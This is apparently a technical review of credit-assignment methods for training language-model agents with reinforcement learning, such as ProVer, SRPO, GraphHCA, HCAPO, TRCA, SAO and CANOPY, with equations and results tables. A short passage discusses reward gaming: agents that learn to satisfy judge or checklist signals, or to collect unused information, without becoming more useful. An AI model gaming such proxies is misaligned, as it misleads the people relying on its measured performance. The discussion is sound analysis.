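Branching only where something important seems to have happened takes less computation. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProVer, which uses a second language model as a judge to choose where to branch. The judge compares a successful attempt with failed ones from the same group and picks a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. ProVer then restores the environment to its states just before and just after the segment and runs eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the difference becomes a bonus added to the shared advantage for the segment's tokens.

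For a segment in the middle of a 20-turn attempt, the 16 continuations generate about as much text as the original group of eight attempts. ProVer generates continuations only for groups with one to three successes, so it rarely does so when the model usually succeeds. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ProVer generated 2% more text on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, and 17% more on a search task. Time per update rose more, by 10% on ALFWorld and 62% on the search task.

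The next table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, with averages for the 2-billion-parameter version in the last column. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. WebShop is a simulated online shop. SPO-chain also uses continuations, but it divides each successful attempt into fixed thirds. GiGPO compares actions taken from repeated states. CriticSearch uses a language model's verdict on each action directly as credit.

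| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search | Average | Average, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 59.8 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 94.3 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 60.6 | 50.5 |
| GiGPO | 97.0 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 55.5 |
| CriticSearch | 95.3 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
| ProVer | 98.3 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 64.4 | 59.4 |

This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are leave-one-out advantages up to a constant factor. The second row is therefore a useful control, because it has as many extra attempts as ProVer has continuations. The extra attempts did not help. The reported spreads come from three evaluations, not three training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to luck in training.

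The judge's choice of segments matters. When Jung and colleagues picked segments at random and kept everything else the same, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% on ALFWorld, 42.8% on search and 42.4% on WebShop, where plain GRPO scored higher. On the search task, continuations confirmed 62.5% of the judge's segments and 19.5% of the random ones. Using a stronger judge did not produce a better agent, perhaps because the continuations had already corrected the weaker judge's errors.

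The difference between the two success rates is unbiased for a given segment, but the full update is biased, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. ProVer keeps positive differences and discards negative ones. If a segment has no effect and the chance of success is one half, eight continuations at each end still produce a positive difference 40% of the time, and the average bonus is 0.10. Useless segments therefore receive some credit, which could explain the poor result with random segments. ProVer also gives no bonus to good steps in failed attempts, because it examines only successful ones.

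### Leave-one-out advantages after a restart

VinePPO and ProVer discard their continuations after measuring values. A program can also train on them, and the leave-one-out formula then applies almost unchanged. Let $K$ continuations start independently from one shared history $h$, with rewards $R_k$, and let $S_k$ be the sum of the scores of the tokens written after $h$. Then

$$\hat g(h)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(R_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j\Big)S_k,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(h)\mid h\big]=\nabla V(h),$$

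where the gradient treats $h$ as fixed. The proof is the one for complete attempts, with the history in place of the prompt.

If the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages are again 1 and −1/3, but they apply only to tokens after the restart. The shared steps cannot account for the difference in reward between continuations, so they receive no gradient and add no noise. If $h$ comes from a fresh attempt and the program chooses the restart point without using the outcome, then on average the estimate equals the part of the true policy gradient that comes from the later decisions.

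Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, train on restarts in this way but do look at the outcome. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), shows the model the numbered steps of its own failed attempt and asks for the first wrong one. The model then writes four continuations from just before that step. The training batch contains these and four ordinary attempts at the same prompt. SRPO uses GRPO's advantages in each group, including the division by the standard deviation, and averages over length, though it could use leave-one-out advantages instead.

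Restart groups do not estimate the gradient of the overall success rate, because restarting from failures overrepresents histories that tend to lead to failure. The ordinary group, in contrast, is biased toward success. The program samples until it finds a failure, removes that failure to use as the starting point, and keeps the successes that came before it. This step removes only failures, although Samanta and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the remaining attempts an unbiased sample. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the expected success rate in the group of four rises to 62%. With rewards of 0 and 1, this bias changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its expected update.

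The argument for targeting errors is that the policy can learn little from most restart points. Let $p$ be the share of situations in which some available action is much better than the policy's average. Samanta and colleagues prove that if a learner can recognize these situations perfectly, it needs only $p^2$ times as many samples to guarantee an improvement as a learner that can't recognize them. At $p=0.1$, it needs a hundredth of the samples, and the guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large.

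In practice, when Claude Opus 4.5 checked where a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had restarted its programs, about half of the restarts came too late because the shared history already contained the error. At least one of four continuations solved the task in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the history contained no error. Even so, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as GRPO on this programming task, while restarting at random steps did about as well as GRPO. The model was tested on its training problems, with some of the unit tests held out.

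The results on reasoning are harder to interpret. After training on 400 olympiad problems, SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six with the OLMo model. But on olympiad problems, the Qwen model scored 25.5% with SRPO, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before training. Its largest gains were on other subjects, such as physics, where the average rose from 26.9% with GRPO to 45.5% with SRPO, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs. Better correction of mathematical errors seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

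### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Attempts at the same task often reach the same state without being restarted from it. For example, several agents may stand in the same simulated kitchen and then take different actions. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) finds these repeated states and compares the discounted returns that followed each action. It adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. The method needs no extra attempts or judge, but it can credit steps separately only where states recur.

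Such a comparison is unbiased if each action is weighted by its attempt's reward minus the average reward of other attempts that visited the same state. Those attempts are independent of the action, so their average is a valid leave-one-out baseline. The attempts may have reached the kitchen by different routes, and an agent that has already searched three cupboards has a different chance of success from one that has just arrived. These differences make the baseline less accurate but do not bias the gradient. In GiGPO, bias comes from discounting, from including each action in its own comparison group and, in some versions, from dividing by the standard deviation. An attempt that returns to the same state can also be counted twice in its own baseline.

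Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get more out of the same attempts by joining them into a graph. Each distinct state is a node, and each observed action is an arrow to the next state. Successful endings have value 1 and failures 0. Every other state's value is the average value of the states that followed it, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1 so that detours cost something. The program repeats this calculation until the values settle, and the credit for an action is

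$$\log\hat\Phi(s')-\log\hat\Phi(s),$$

where $\hat\Phi$ is the estimated value and the action leads from $s$ to $s'$.

Suppose eight attempts reach a kitchen. Four go to the fridge, and three of them succeed. The other four go to the sink, and one succeeds. Ignoring the discount, the values are 0.75 at the fridge, 0.25 at the sink and 0.5 in the kitchen. The step to the fridge gets a credit of +0.41, and the step to the sink gets −0.69. The one failed attempt that went to the fridge still gets positive credit for that step, which it could never get from an advantage shared across all its steps.

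GraphHCA then standardizes the credits of all actions taken from the same state, which discards much of this detail. If two actions are equally common, their credits always become +1 and −1, even when their success rates are 0.51 and 0.49. Small differences therefore gain as much influence as large ones, as they do when GRPO divides graded rewards by their standard deviation.

The graph also introduces a bias that simple grouping avoids, because it replaces an attempt's own outcome with a value pooled from attempts with different histories. Zhu and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that actions have predictable results and that the chance of success depends only on the current state, not on the time already spent or anything the agent remembers. A model that reads its whole history violates the second assumption whenever it uses what it has learned along the way. States that appear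 only once get no step credit.

On ALFWorld, GraphHCA's success rate was up to 24.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than that of the best competing method with step-level credit. ALFWorld suits the approach because its rooms and objects recur constantly. The environment matters: in ProVer's comparison using the 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 3 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld but 5 points lower on WebShop.

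Search agents rarely see the same page of results after the same queries. *EG-GRPO* (2026) instead defines an agent's state as the set of required facts it has found so far. Two agents with the same facts then belong in the same group, whatever queries they used. When exact matches are scarce, the method relaxes the definition in stages, which gives more steps some credit but compares less similar situations. Somebody also has to prepare a list of required facts for every training question.

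### Asking what the outcome says about an action

A different calculation starts from the end of the attempt. Suppose the model takes a certain action 20% of the time in some situation, but 40% of the attempts that go on to succeed from there took it. The action is twice as common among successes, so it doubles the chance of success. In symbols, Bayes' rule gives

$$\rho=\frac{P(a\mid h,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid h)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid h)},\qquad A=V(h)\,(\rho-1).$$

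If the chance of success was 0.3 before the action, it is 0.6 afterward, and the advantage is 0.3. The exact ratio therefore contains the same information as the values. GraphHCA's credit is the logarithm of this ratio, computed from the graph.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio with the model itself. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action it took. This requires one more pass through the model but no extra attempts. The method assumes that these probabilities match those among attempts that actually succeed, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

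The denominator is a bigger problem. HCAPO divides by the average of the new probabilities over all the steps in the attempt, rather than by the action's original probability, so it measures how predictable an action is compared with the other actions in the attempt. Suppose a routine action has probability 0.95 both before and after the model learns the outcome, and a decisive one rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The true ratios are 1 and 4. If the average over the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO's ratios, before any limits, are 1.6 and 0.7, so the routine action gains credit and the decisive one loses it.

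HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the attempt's reward. The result is zero for every step of a failed attempt, so HCAPO cannot pick out the good ones. In successful attempts it discards negative corrections, which limits the damage from bad estimates but also means that wasted steps don't lose credit. These changes bias the gradient.

The reported gains are still large. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Tan and colleagues raised the success rate from 66.1% with GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. Spreading credit over neighboring steps raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9%. An estimate with these flaws may still help if it tends to favor purposeful actions over malformed or aimless ones, which are common in a small model's early attempts.

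### Rewarding visible progress

Methods that learn from successes have few to learn from at the start of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups, no attempt succeeded. Yet human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were informative, such as those that made measurable progress.

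TRCA (Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment) rewards such actions directly. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. Each item describes useful information the agent might uncover, a subgoal it might complete, or an invalid action. During training, the program checks each action and its result against the list, without calling a judge. One part of the reward counts every item an action satisfies, and the other counts an item only the first time, so the agent cannot keep earning that part by repeating itself.

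This changes the agent's training objective. Over an attempt, the first-time rewards add up to the share of the checklist completed, weighted by category, whether or not the task succeeds. An agent can therefore earn them by collecting information it never uses. The outcome reward counteracts this, but it gives no signal in the groups where the checklist matters most. The method therefore gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the success rate, and it works only if the checklist describes real progress.

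Zhang and colleagues include RLOO in their comparison. The table shows the success rates of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on two kinds of ALFWorld task. GraphGPO is an earlier graph-based method that rewards actions for shortening the path to success.

| Method | Cleaning an object | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.1 | 64.8 |
| RLOO | 71.0 | 88.3 |
| GRPO | 73.9 | 82.9 |
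| GiGPO | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| GraphGPO | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| HCAPO | 97.6 | 88.6 |
| TRCA | 92.5 | 95.9 |

On the cleaning tasks, every method with step credit beats RLOO by at least 17 points. On the picking tasks, the lead is between 0.3 and 10 points. No method is best at both, and the standard deviations are mostly between 2 and 7 points, so the order among the step-level methods is weak evidence of which is better. These are also ideal conditions for step credit, because the model is small, it fails often for simple reasons, and the simulator's output shows clearly whether each action worked.

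Using language models to judge progress carries another risk. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that the step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to score well by satisfying those assumptions without becoming more useful. In the ProVer experiments, the same model chose the segments and graded the final search answers, but its choices affected the training signal only through continuations scored by exact match. This limits the risk in ProVer, but CriticSearch had no such check.

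### Measuring what a search found

For search agents, the retrieved documents offer a less subjective measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, give a frozen copy of the policy the question and the documents found so far, and measure the probability it assigns to the known correct answer. A search earns credit if its documents, and those that later searches add, raise that probability. The frozen copy is not given the agent's reasoning or queries, so the agent cannot raise its score by writing likely answers in them.

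The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose it is −8 before any search and −4, −7 and −7 after each of three searches. In the ECA-Horizon version, the return for a search is the final score minus the score just before that search, divided by 6 to keep the scale small. The three searches therefore get returns of +0.17, −0.5 and 0. The program then standardizes each return, limits its size, and adds a tenth of the result to the shared advantage, but only for that search and the reasoning that led to it. A search that finds nothing new cannot receive positive credit.

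The standardization uses a variant of the leave-one-out baseline. The program splits the eight attempts into two random groups of four and compares each attempt with the mean and standard deviation of the other group. Using all eight attempts, including the one being judged, lowered the average score of a closely related version from 38.1% to 36.0%. If only one of the eight attempts finds a useful document, including that attempt in its own statistics gives it a standardized score of 2.47, no matter how useful the document was. Leaving an attempt out does more here than rescale the result by a constant, because the method also divides by the standard deviation.

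Wang and colleagues trained every method on the same questions with the same number of attempts. The scores are exact-match accuracy averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| RLOO | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| GiGPO | 37.0 | 41.1 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.2 | 42.6 |

ECA-Horizon's lead over RLOO is 2.8 points with the smaller model and 2.1 with the larger. These leads are much smaller than the gains on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks. There is no measure of how much results vary between training runs, but RLOO is 1.8 points behind GRPO at one model size and 2.7 points ahead at the other, which suggests chance could explain differences this large. One of the seven sets has only 125 questions but counts as much as the others, so seven extra correct answers there account for 0.8 points of the larger model's lead.

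The agents' behavior gives clearer evidence of what shared credit does. After RLOO training, the smaller model repeated a query in 54% of its attempts, up from 24% before training. After training with ECA-Horizon, it did so in 25%. A shared advantage rewards these repeats whenever the attempt succeeds, whereas ECA gives them none of its extra credit. The larger model rarely repeated queries under any method.

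With the smaller model, ECA also gave some signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt failed. RLOO's advantages are all zero in such groups. But a signal alone was not enough to improve on GRPO, since a version that credited only the words of the query, and not the reasoning before it, produced a signal just as often but scored 35.3%, below GRPO. On a collection of news articles that none of the agents had trained on, ECA-Horizon scored higher than RLOO with the larger model (89.2% to 88.1%) but lower with the smaller one (82.5% to 83.5%).

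The normalization, limits and rule against repeated results all bias the gradient. The measure can also miss useful work. In a question with several parts, the first search may find only the name needed for the second search. If the first search's documents do not make the final answer more probable, that search earns credit only when a later one finds the rest, so an agent that finds the right name and then wastes its remaining searches gets nothing extra for finding it.

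## Do long tasks need a learned critic after all?

A critic can credit steps using only the text of the attempt, while methods without a critic need something more, such as an environment that can restart, states that recur or a checklist for every type of task. Most language model developers had stopped using critics, but in June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model trained on long tasks with PPO and a critic.

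### Why Z.ai went back to PPO

Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that attempts at GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that the team split them into pieces, which it could not easily average. The team therefore switched to PPO, whose critic evaluates each attempt on its own. GLM-5.2 is meant mainly for long tasks, and SemiAnalysis gives its context length as one million tokens.

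The pieces come from context compaction, in which an agent running out of context summarizes its work and continues from the summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for this that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. In the paper's experiments, the agent writes a summary when it has fewer than 10,240 tokens left, then continues with that summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times, so an attempt has between one and seven pieces, counting the summaries. The success rate depended on the quality of the summaries. With the working model fixed, it ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

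Group comparisons remain valid with compaction. The policy writes the summaries, so their tokens are ordinary actions, and the leave-one-out estimate stays unbiased if every token in every piece of an attempt gets the same advantage. But if the program treats pieces as separate members of the group, attempts with more pieces count more toward the average reward. Suppose one attempt succeeds in a single piece and three others fail after seven pieces each. The average reward is 0.25 over attempts but about 0.05 over pieces.

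Li, Hou and colleagues give two further reasons for preferring a critic. Attempts at the same task vary more in duration when some of them stop to write summaries, so a group takes longer to complete. Later pieces of an attempt also start from different summaries, and a critic can value each starting point separately, whereas a group average cannot.

They compared their method with SUPO, which gives every piece of an attempt the same group-relative advantage. The model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage it solved of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

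| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO (groups, no critic) | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL (critic) | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL, no discount for the length of later pieces | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| CompactionRL, without weighting all tokens equally | 60.0 | 21.3 |

The critic-based method leads SUPO by 4.6 points, or about nine tasks, on SWE-bench Verified. But the lead disappears when tokens are not all weighted equally, so the critic alone was not enough to produce it.

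*RECAP* (2026) raises a problem that applies to both methods. The final reward supervises a summary only indirectly, because the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. *RECAP* adds a training signal that evaluates each compaction directly. A critic could in principle provide such a signal by comparing its value estimates before and after a summary, but only if those estimates distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

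### From predicted values to token advantages

Write $\hat V(h_t)$ for the critic's prediction. The predicted contribution of token $t$ is $\hat\delta_t=\hat V(h_{t+1})-\hat V(h_t)$, with the actual reward $R$ in place of the prediction once the attempt ends. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds a discounted share of the later contributions:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\lambda^{k-t}\,\hat\delta_k .$$

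The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. When $\lambda=0$, each token's advantage is its own predicted contribution. When $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-\hat V(h_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. In the earlier example of a failed mathematics attempt, the three steps contributed +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. If we treat each step as one decision, $\lambda=0.5$ gives advantages of −0.08, −0.75 and −0.10, and $\lambda=1$ gives −0.5, −0.8 and −0.1.

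With perfect predictions, every $\lambda$ gives the right gradient on average, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, prove. If the critic's prediction at $h_k$ is wrong by $e_k$, the bias is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t<k}\lambda^{k-t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g_t\,e_k].$$

At $\lambda=1$, the bias is zero however bad the critic is. When $\lambda<1$, an error in the critic does harm if it depends on what the policy chose earlier. For instance, if the critic overrates confident prose, training encourages the tokens that lead to it.

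An untrained critic causes a different problem in long responses. If it predicts the same value everywhere, every predicted contribution is zero except the last, where the reward arrives. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 positions before the end gets 0.6% of that last contribution, and a token 1,000 positions before the end gets practically nothing.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tackled both problems in *VAPO*, a version of PPO for long reasoning. They trained the critic before updating the policy, and had it learn from final outcomes instead of its own later predictions. For the policy they used $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\alpha$ a constant, so that the reward reaches further back in longer responses. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO, which has no critic. Without the critic's advance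 training, the model scored only 11%.

### One trajectory per prompt

Z.ai also used SAO, a method from *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). SAO is for asynchronous training, in which some GPUs generate attempts while others update the policy. With groups, a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest attempt at the same prompt, and it becomes stale because the policy keeps changing in the meantime. SAO makes one attempt at each prompt and trains on it as soon as it is available. Its batches contain one attempt at each of 128 prompts, whereas the GRPO runs it is compared with use eight attempts at each of 16 prompts.

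A single attempt has no others to supply its baseline, so everything depends on the critic. Hou and colleagues train it in four ways that differ from ordinary PPO:

- They pretrain it on a large collection of attempts.
- They update it twice for every update of the policy.
- They freeze its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, because training those layers produced very large gradients.
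- They skip the environment's replies, linking the value at the end of one action directly to the value at the start of the next. The critic therefore never has to value a half-read error message.

The last token of an action then gets credit for whatever the reply contains, including luck, which averages out but adds noise to that token's advantage. Giving each turn a single advantage, rather than one per token, did worse. After 400 updates, the better of two such versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, against 89.8% with token-level advantages.

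SAO also changes clipping. It divides a token's current probability by the one the generating program recorded, and drops the token from the update if the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 for mathematics, 0.2 to 4 for coding). Unlike PPO's clipping, this limits high ratios even when the advantage is negative. But it also drops tokens whose probabilities have moved too far in the wrong direction, so old samples can no longer correct them.

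In practice, SAO's critic works mostly as a baseline that changes from token to token, and only partly assigns credit to individual steps. Hou and colleagues use VAPO's length-dependent $\lambda$ with $\alpha=1.5$, which still gives the outcome a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of a response, whatever its length. If the three steps of the failed mathematics attempt are equally long, even a perfect critic would give the good first step a credit of about −0.32. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token response, the mean squared weight would be about 0.084, a third of the figure for a shared advantage but still far above the 0.00005 that exact contributions would give.

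On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 23.0% of tasks before training, 27.0% after GRPO with SAO's clipping, and 29.8% after SAO. The 2.8-point difference between the two methods amounts to 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

### Better credit or fresher data?

SAO's lead over GRPO could come from the critic, from not waiting for a group, or from having eight times as many different prompts in each batch. The experiments on mathematics with a Python tool help separate these explanations. The scores are percentages on two sets of competition problems.

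| Method | Waits for a group | Critic | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | No | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | Yes | No | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| One attempt, average of the prompt's last 8 rewards as baseline | No | No | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| SAO with one critic update per batch | No | Yes | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO | No | Yes | 97.3 | 74.8 |

The clipping made the largest difference. It raised GRPO's scores by 9 and 16 points, mostly by preventing a collapse after about 160 updates. The rest of SAO added about 4 more points. VAPO without this clipping also collapsed, after about 90 updates, so a critic does not protect training from stale data.

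The version that used an average of past rewards as its baseline scored well below GRPO with the same clipping, even though its attempts did not wait for a group. Those rewards came from older policies, which makes their average a weak substitute for a group average. The table has no version that combines a critic with groups, so it does not show how much SAO gains from fresher data alone.

Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, independently tested a version of SAO. SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so they started theirs from a copy of the policy and called the result LiSAO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 updates and averaged its scores over three years of AIME problems. On reasoning in text alone, LiSAO scored 61.9% and GRPO 63.6%. When the model could run Python over several turns, LiSAO scored 63.2% and GRPO 61.8%. LiSAO avoids waiting in both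 settings, so fresher data should have helped in both. Better credit should help most when an attempt contains several decisions, which fits these results. But a lead of 1.4 points is small, and LiSAO also had SAO's clipping, which this version of GRPO lacked.

Without pretraining, the critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average return for roughly the first 20 policy updates. After 100 updates, LiSAO was 9.9 points behind GRPO on reasoning and 6.0 behind on tool use.

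Bai and colleagues therefore built Li2SAO, which starts with groups of eight attempts and switches to single attempts after about 140 updates. During the group phase, the critic learns to predict how far above or below its group's average each attempt will score, so it cannot reduce its error just by recognizing easy prompts, as the critic in VinePPO's test may have done. Li2SAO scored highest in both settings, with 67.0% and 64.6%.

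They also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software, with up to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens of context. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified, in percent.

| Method | Critic | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 21.6 | 49.2 |
| GRPO | No | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| GSPO | No | 25.8 | 53.6 |
| LiSAO | Yes | 25.4 | 53.2 |
| Li2SAO | Yes, after a group phase | 27.2 | 54.2 |

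LiSAO beats GRPO by four tasks on one model and two on the other, but loses to GSPO, which uses groups, on both models. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. SAO's larger lead over GRPO may therefore depend on its pretrained critic, which few other developers could reproduce.

The gain from not waiting shows most clearly in training time. With eight GPUs split evenly between generation and updates, 500 updates on the reasoning task took 51.5 hours with GRPO and 31.8 with LiSAO. Moving two more GPUs to generation cut GRPO's time to 36.4 hours, so much of the gap came from the even split. Compared with this better-tuned version of GRPO, LiSAO took 13% less time on reasoning and 10% less on tool use, even counting the time spent training its critic.

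### The case for more attempts instead

Training on outcomes alone often stops improving on long tasks, and developers usually respond by adding step rewards, worked examples or libraries of skills. Pu and colleagues think that many developers have misdiagnosed the problem, which they blame on two common practices. The first is using small groups, which usually give no gradient on hard tasks. The second is training repeatedly on a small pool of tasks, which narrows the policy until it stops exploring, an effect they call policy drift.

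The CANOPY method uses no critic and no step rewards. On AppWorld, each update uses 2,880 attempts, 32 at each of 90 tasks, and the program discards them after the update. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A light penalty keeps the policy near the original model, and every token has equal weight. The program removes attempts that fail because of a server fault, but it counts an attempt that runs out of turns or writes an infinite loop as a failure.

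The trained model completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test and 67.6% of a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps. In those runs it had up to 100 turns, twice the limit in training. With the same limit, the original model averaged 32.4% on the normal test, or 58.9% when counting the best of four attempts at each task. Training therefore did more than make the model's occasional successes more frequent.

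Pu and colleagues then retrained the model six times, changing one setting each time. Each score is the average of four runs on the normal test, with the 50-turn limit used in training.

| Version | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Each attempt's loss averaged separately | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
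| No penalty for drift | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1 | −17.4 |

These results fit the diagnosis, but the two largest effects are hard to interpret. The run with groups of 8 used only a quarter as many attempts, so either the group size or the number of attempts could explain the difference. The number of attempts is the more likely cause, since the expected leave-one-out update per attempt is the same at every group size. The run with two updates per batch also used half as many attempts for each update. It ended with the same loss of variety as the run without a drift penalty, yet clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of its tokens. In the LOOP experiments on the same benchmark, several updates per batch had worked better than one, so these results don't establish a general rule about reusing attempts.

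Reliable software mattered more than any of these settings. Before Pu and colleagues stabilized the AppWorld servers, similar runs stopped improving at about 47%. Afterward, comparable methods reached 73% to 74%. A faulty server gives good attempts a reward of 0, and a critic trained on those rewards would also learn to undervalue good attempts.

The same principles also worked for software repair. With groups of 16, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Pu and colleagues excluded training tasks from any repository in the benchmark, so the improvement cannot have come from studying the same codebases during this training.

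The experiments show that large groups and outcome rewards can be enough on these tasks. Because none of the six variants has a critic, the experiments don't show whether using one would have improved the results or reduced the number of attempts needed.

### Would a critic discourage useful mistakes?

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, gives another reason for doing without a critic. Suppose the model takes a wrong step, notices the mistake and still reaches the right answer. An accurate critic would penalize the wrong step because that step lowered the chance of success. The Kimi Team suspected that this penalty would discourage the trial and error from which a model learns to correct itself. Rewarding the whole attempt reinforces both the mistake and the correction.

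Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.8, falls to 0.3 after the mistake, returns to 0.8 after the repair and reaches 1 with the answer. Exact credit gives the mistake −0.5, the repair +0.5 and the final step +0.2. A shared advantage gives all three +0.2. Exact credit penalizes the mistake, but it also rewards the repair more than twice as strongly as the shared advantage does.

The two methods also have the same gradient on average, so in the long run a shared advantage discourages wrong steps as much as the other method does. The Kimi Team hoped to keep reinforcing mistakes that the model later repairs, but Lou and colleagues try to remove this reinforcement as positive-credit contamination.

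The remaining argument is that noisy credit may give a model more time to practice repairing mistakes, since a model that rarely makes them gets few chances to learn how. A learned critic may also undervalue an unusual approach because its training data contains few examples of such approaches succeeding. Both effects are plausible, but testing them would require training models with and without a critic, then measuring how well each recovers from deliberately inserted errors.

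### What favors each method

The claims on the two sides are compatible. SAO and CANOPY both learn from a single reward at the end of each attempt, and SAO's critic only turns that reward into different weights for different tokens. SAO's results also support Pu and colleagues' argument that outcome rewards can suffice without step rewards. The two sides disagree about where the baseline should come from, and their experiments also differ in almost everything else.

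| Experiment | Parameters | Attempts per prompt | Token limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANOPY, AppWorld | 14 billion | 32 | 33,000 |
| CANOPY, software repair | 9 billion | 16 | 37,000 |
| SAO, software repair | 30 billion | 1 | 128,000 |
| CompactionRL, software repair | 106 billion | 1 | 80,000, with up to three compactions |

CANOPY's gain of 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified is hardly comparable with SAO's 6.8, because the models, training tasks and agent software all differ. CANOPY's run also used about 266,000 attempts, while Bai and colleagues used 51,200 for each of theirs.

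Length alone does not determine whether a task needs a learned critic. CANOPY's AppWorld attempts averaged 11,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about tasks that fill a context several times over. But Tai and colleagues trained a research agent with groups of 16 on attempts of up to 128,000 tokens, and GRPO improved both 30-billion-parameter models at that limit. Uneven duration is a better reason to avoid groups, since one slow attempt delays all the others. Compaction makes durations more uneven and gives a critic more distinct situations to evaluate.

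Model size matters even less in deciding whether to use a critic. The largest model in these experiments had one, but LiSAO's critic gave a 4-billion-parameter model a small lead on tool use. A critic as large as the policy adds the same amount of memory per parameter at any scale, so the choice depends more on the hardware available.

Groups of attempts suit tasks that a program can restart identically with little compute, such as problems in a software container. They also suit training sets with few distinct tasks. CANOPY makes 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks and so measures each task's success rate directly, whereas a critic would have to learn from limited variety. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the critic that did worst on AppWorld had tasks from only 24 scenarios to learn from.

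A critic is the natural choice when a task happens only once, as in a conversation with a real user. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed during training, from cute to melodramatic to classical. SAO adapted quickly after each change, while a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly because it still included rewards from the previous style. Another language model stood in for the user, so the experiment tested adaptation to a changing reward but not to real people.

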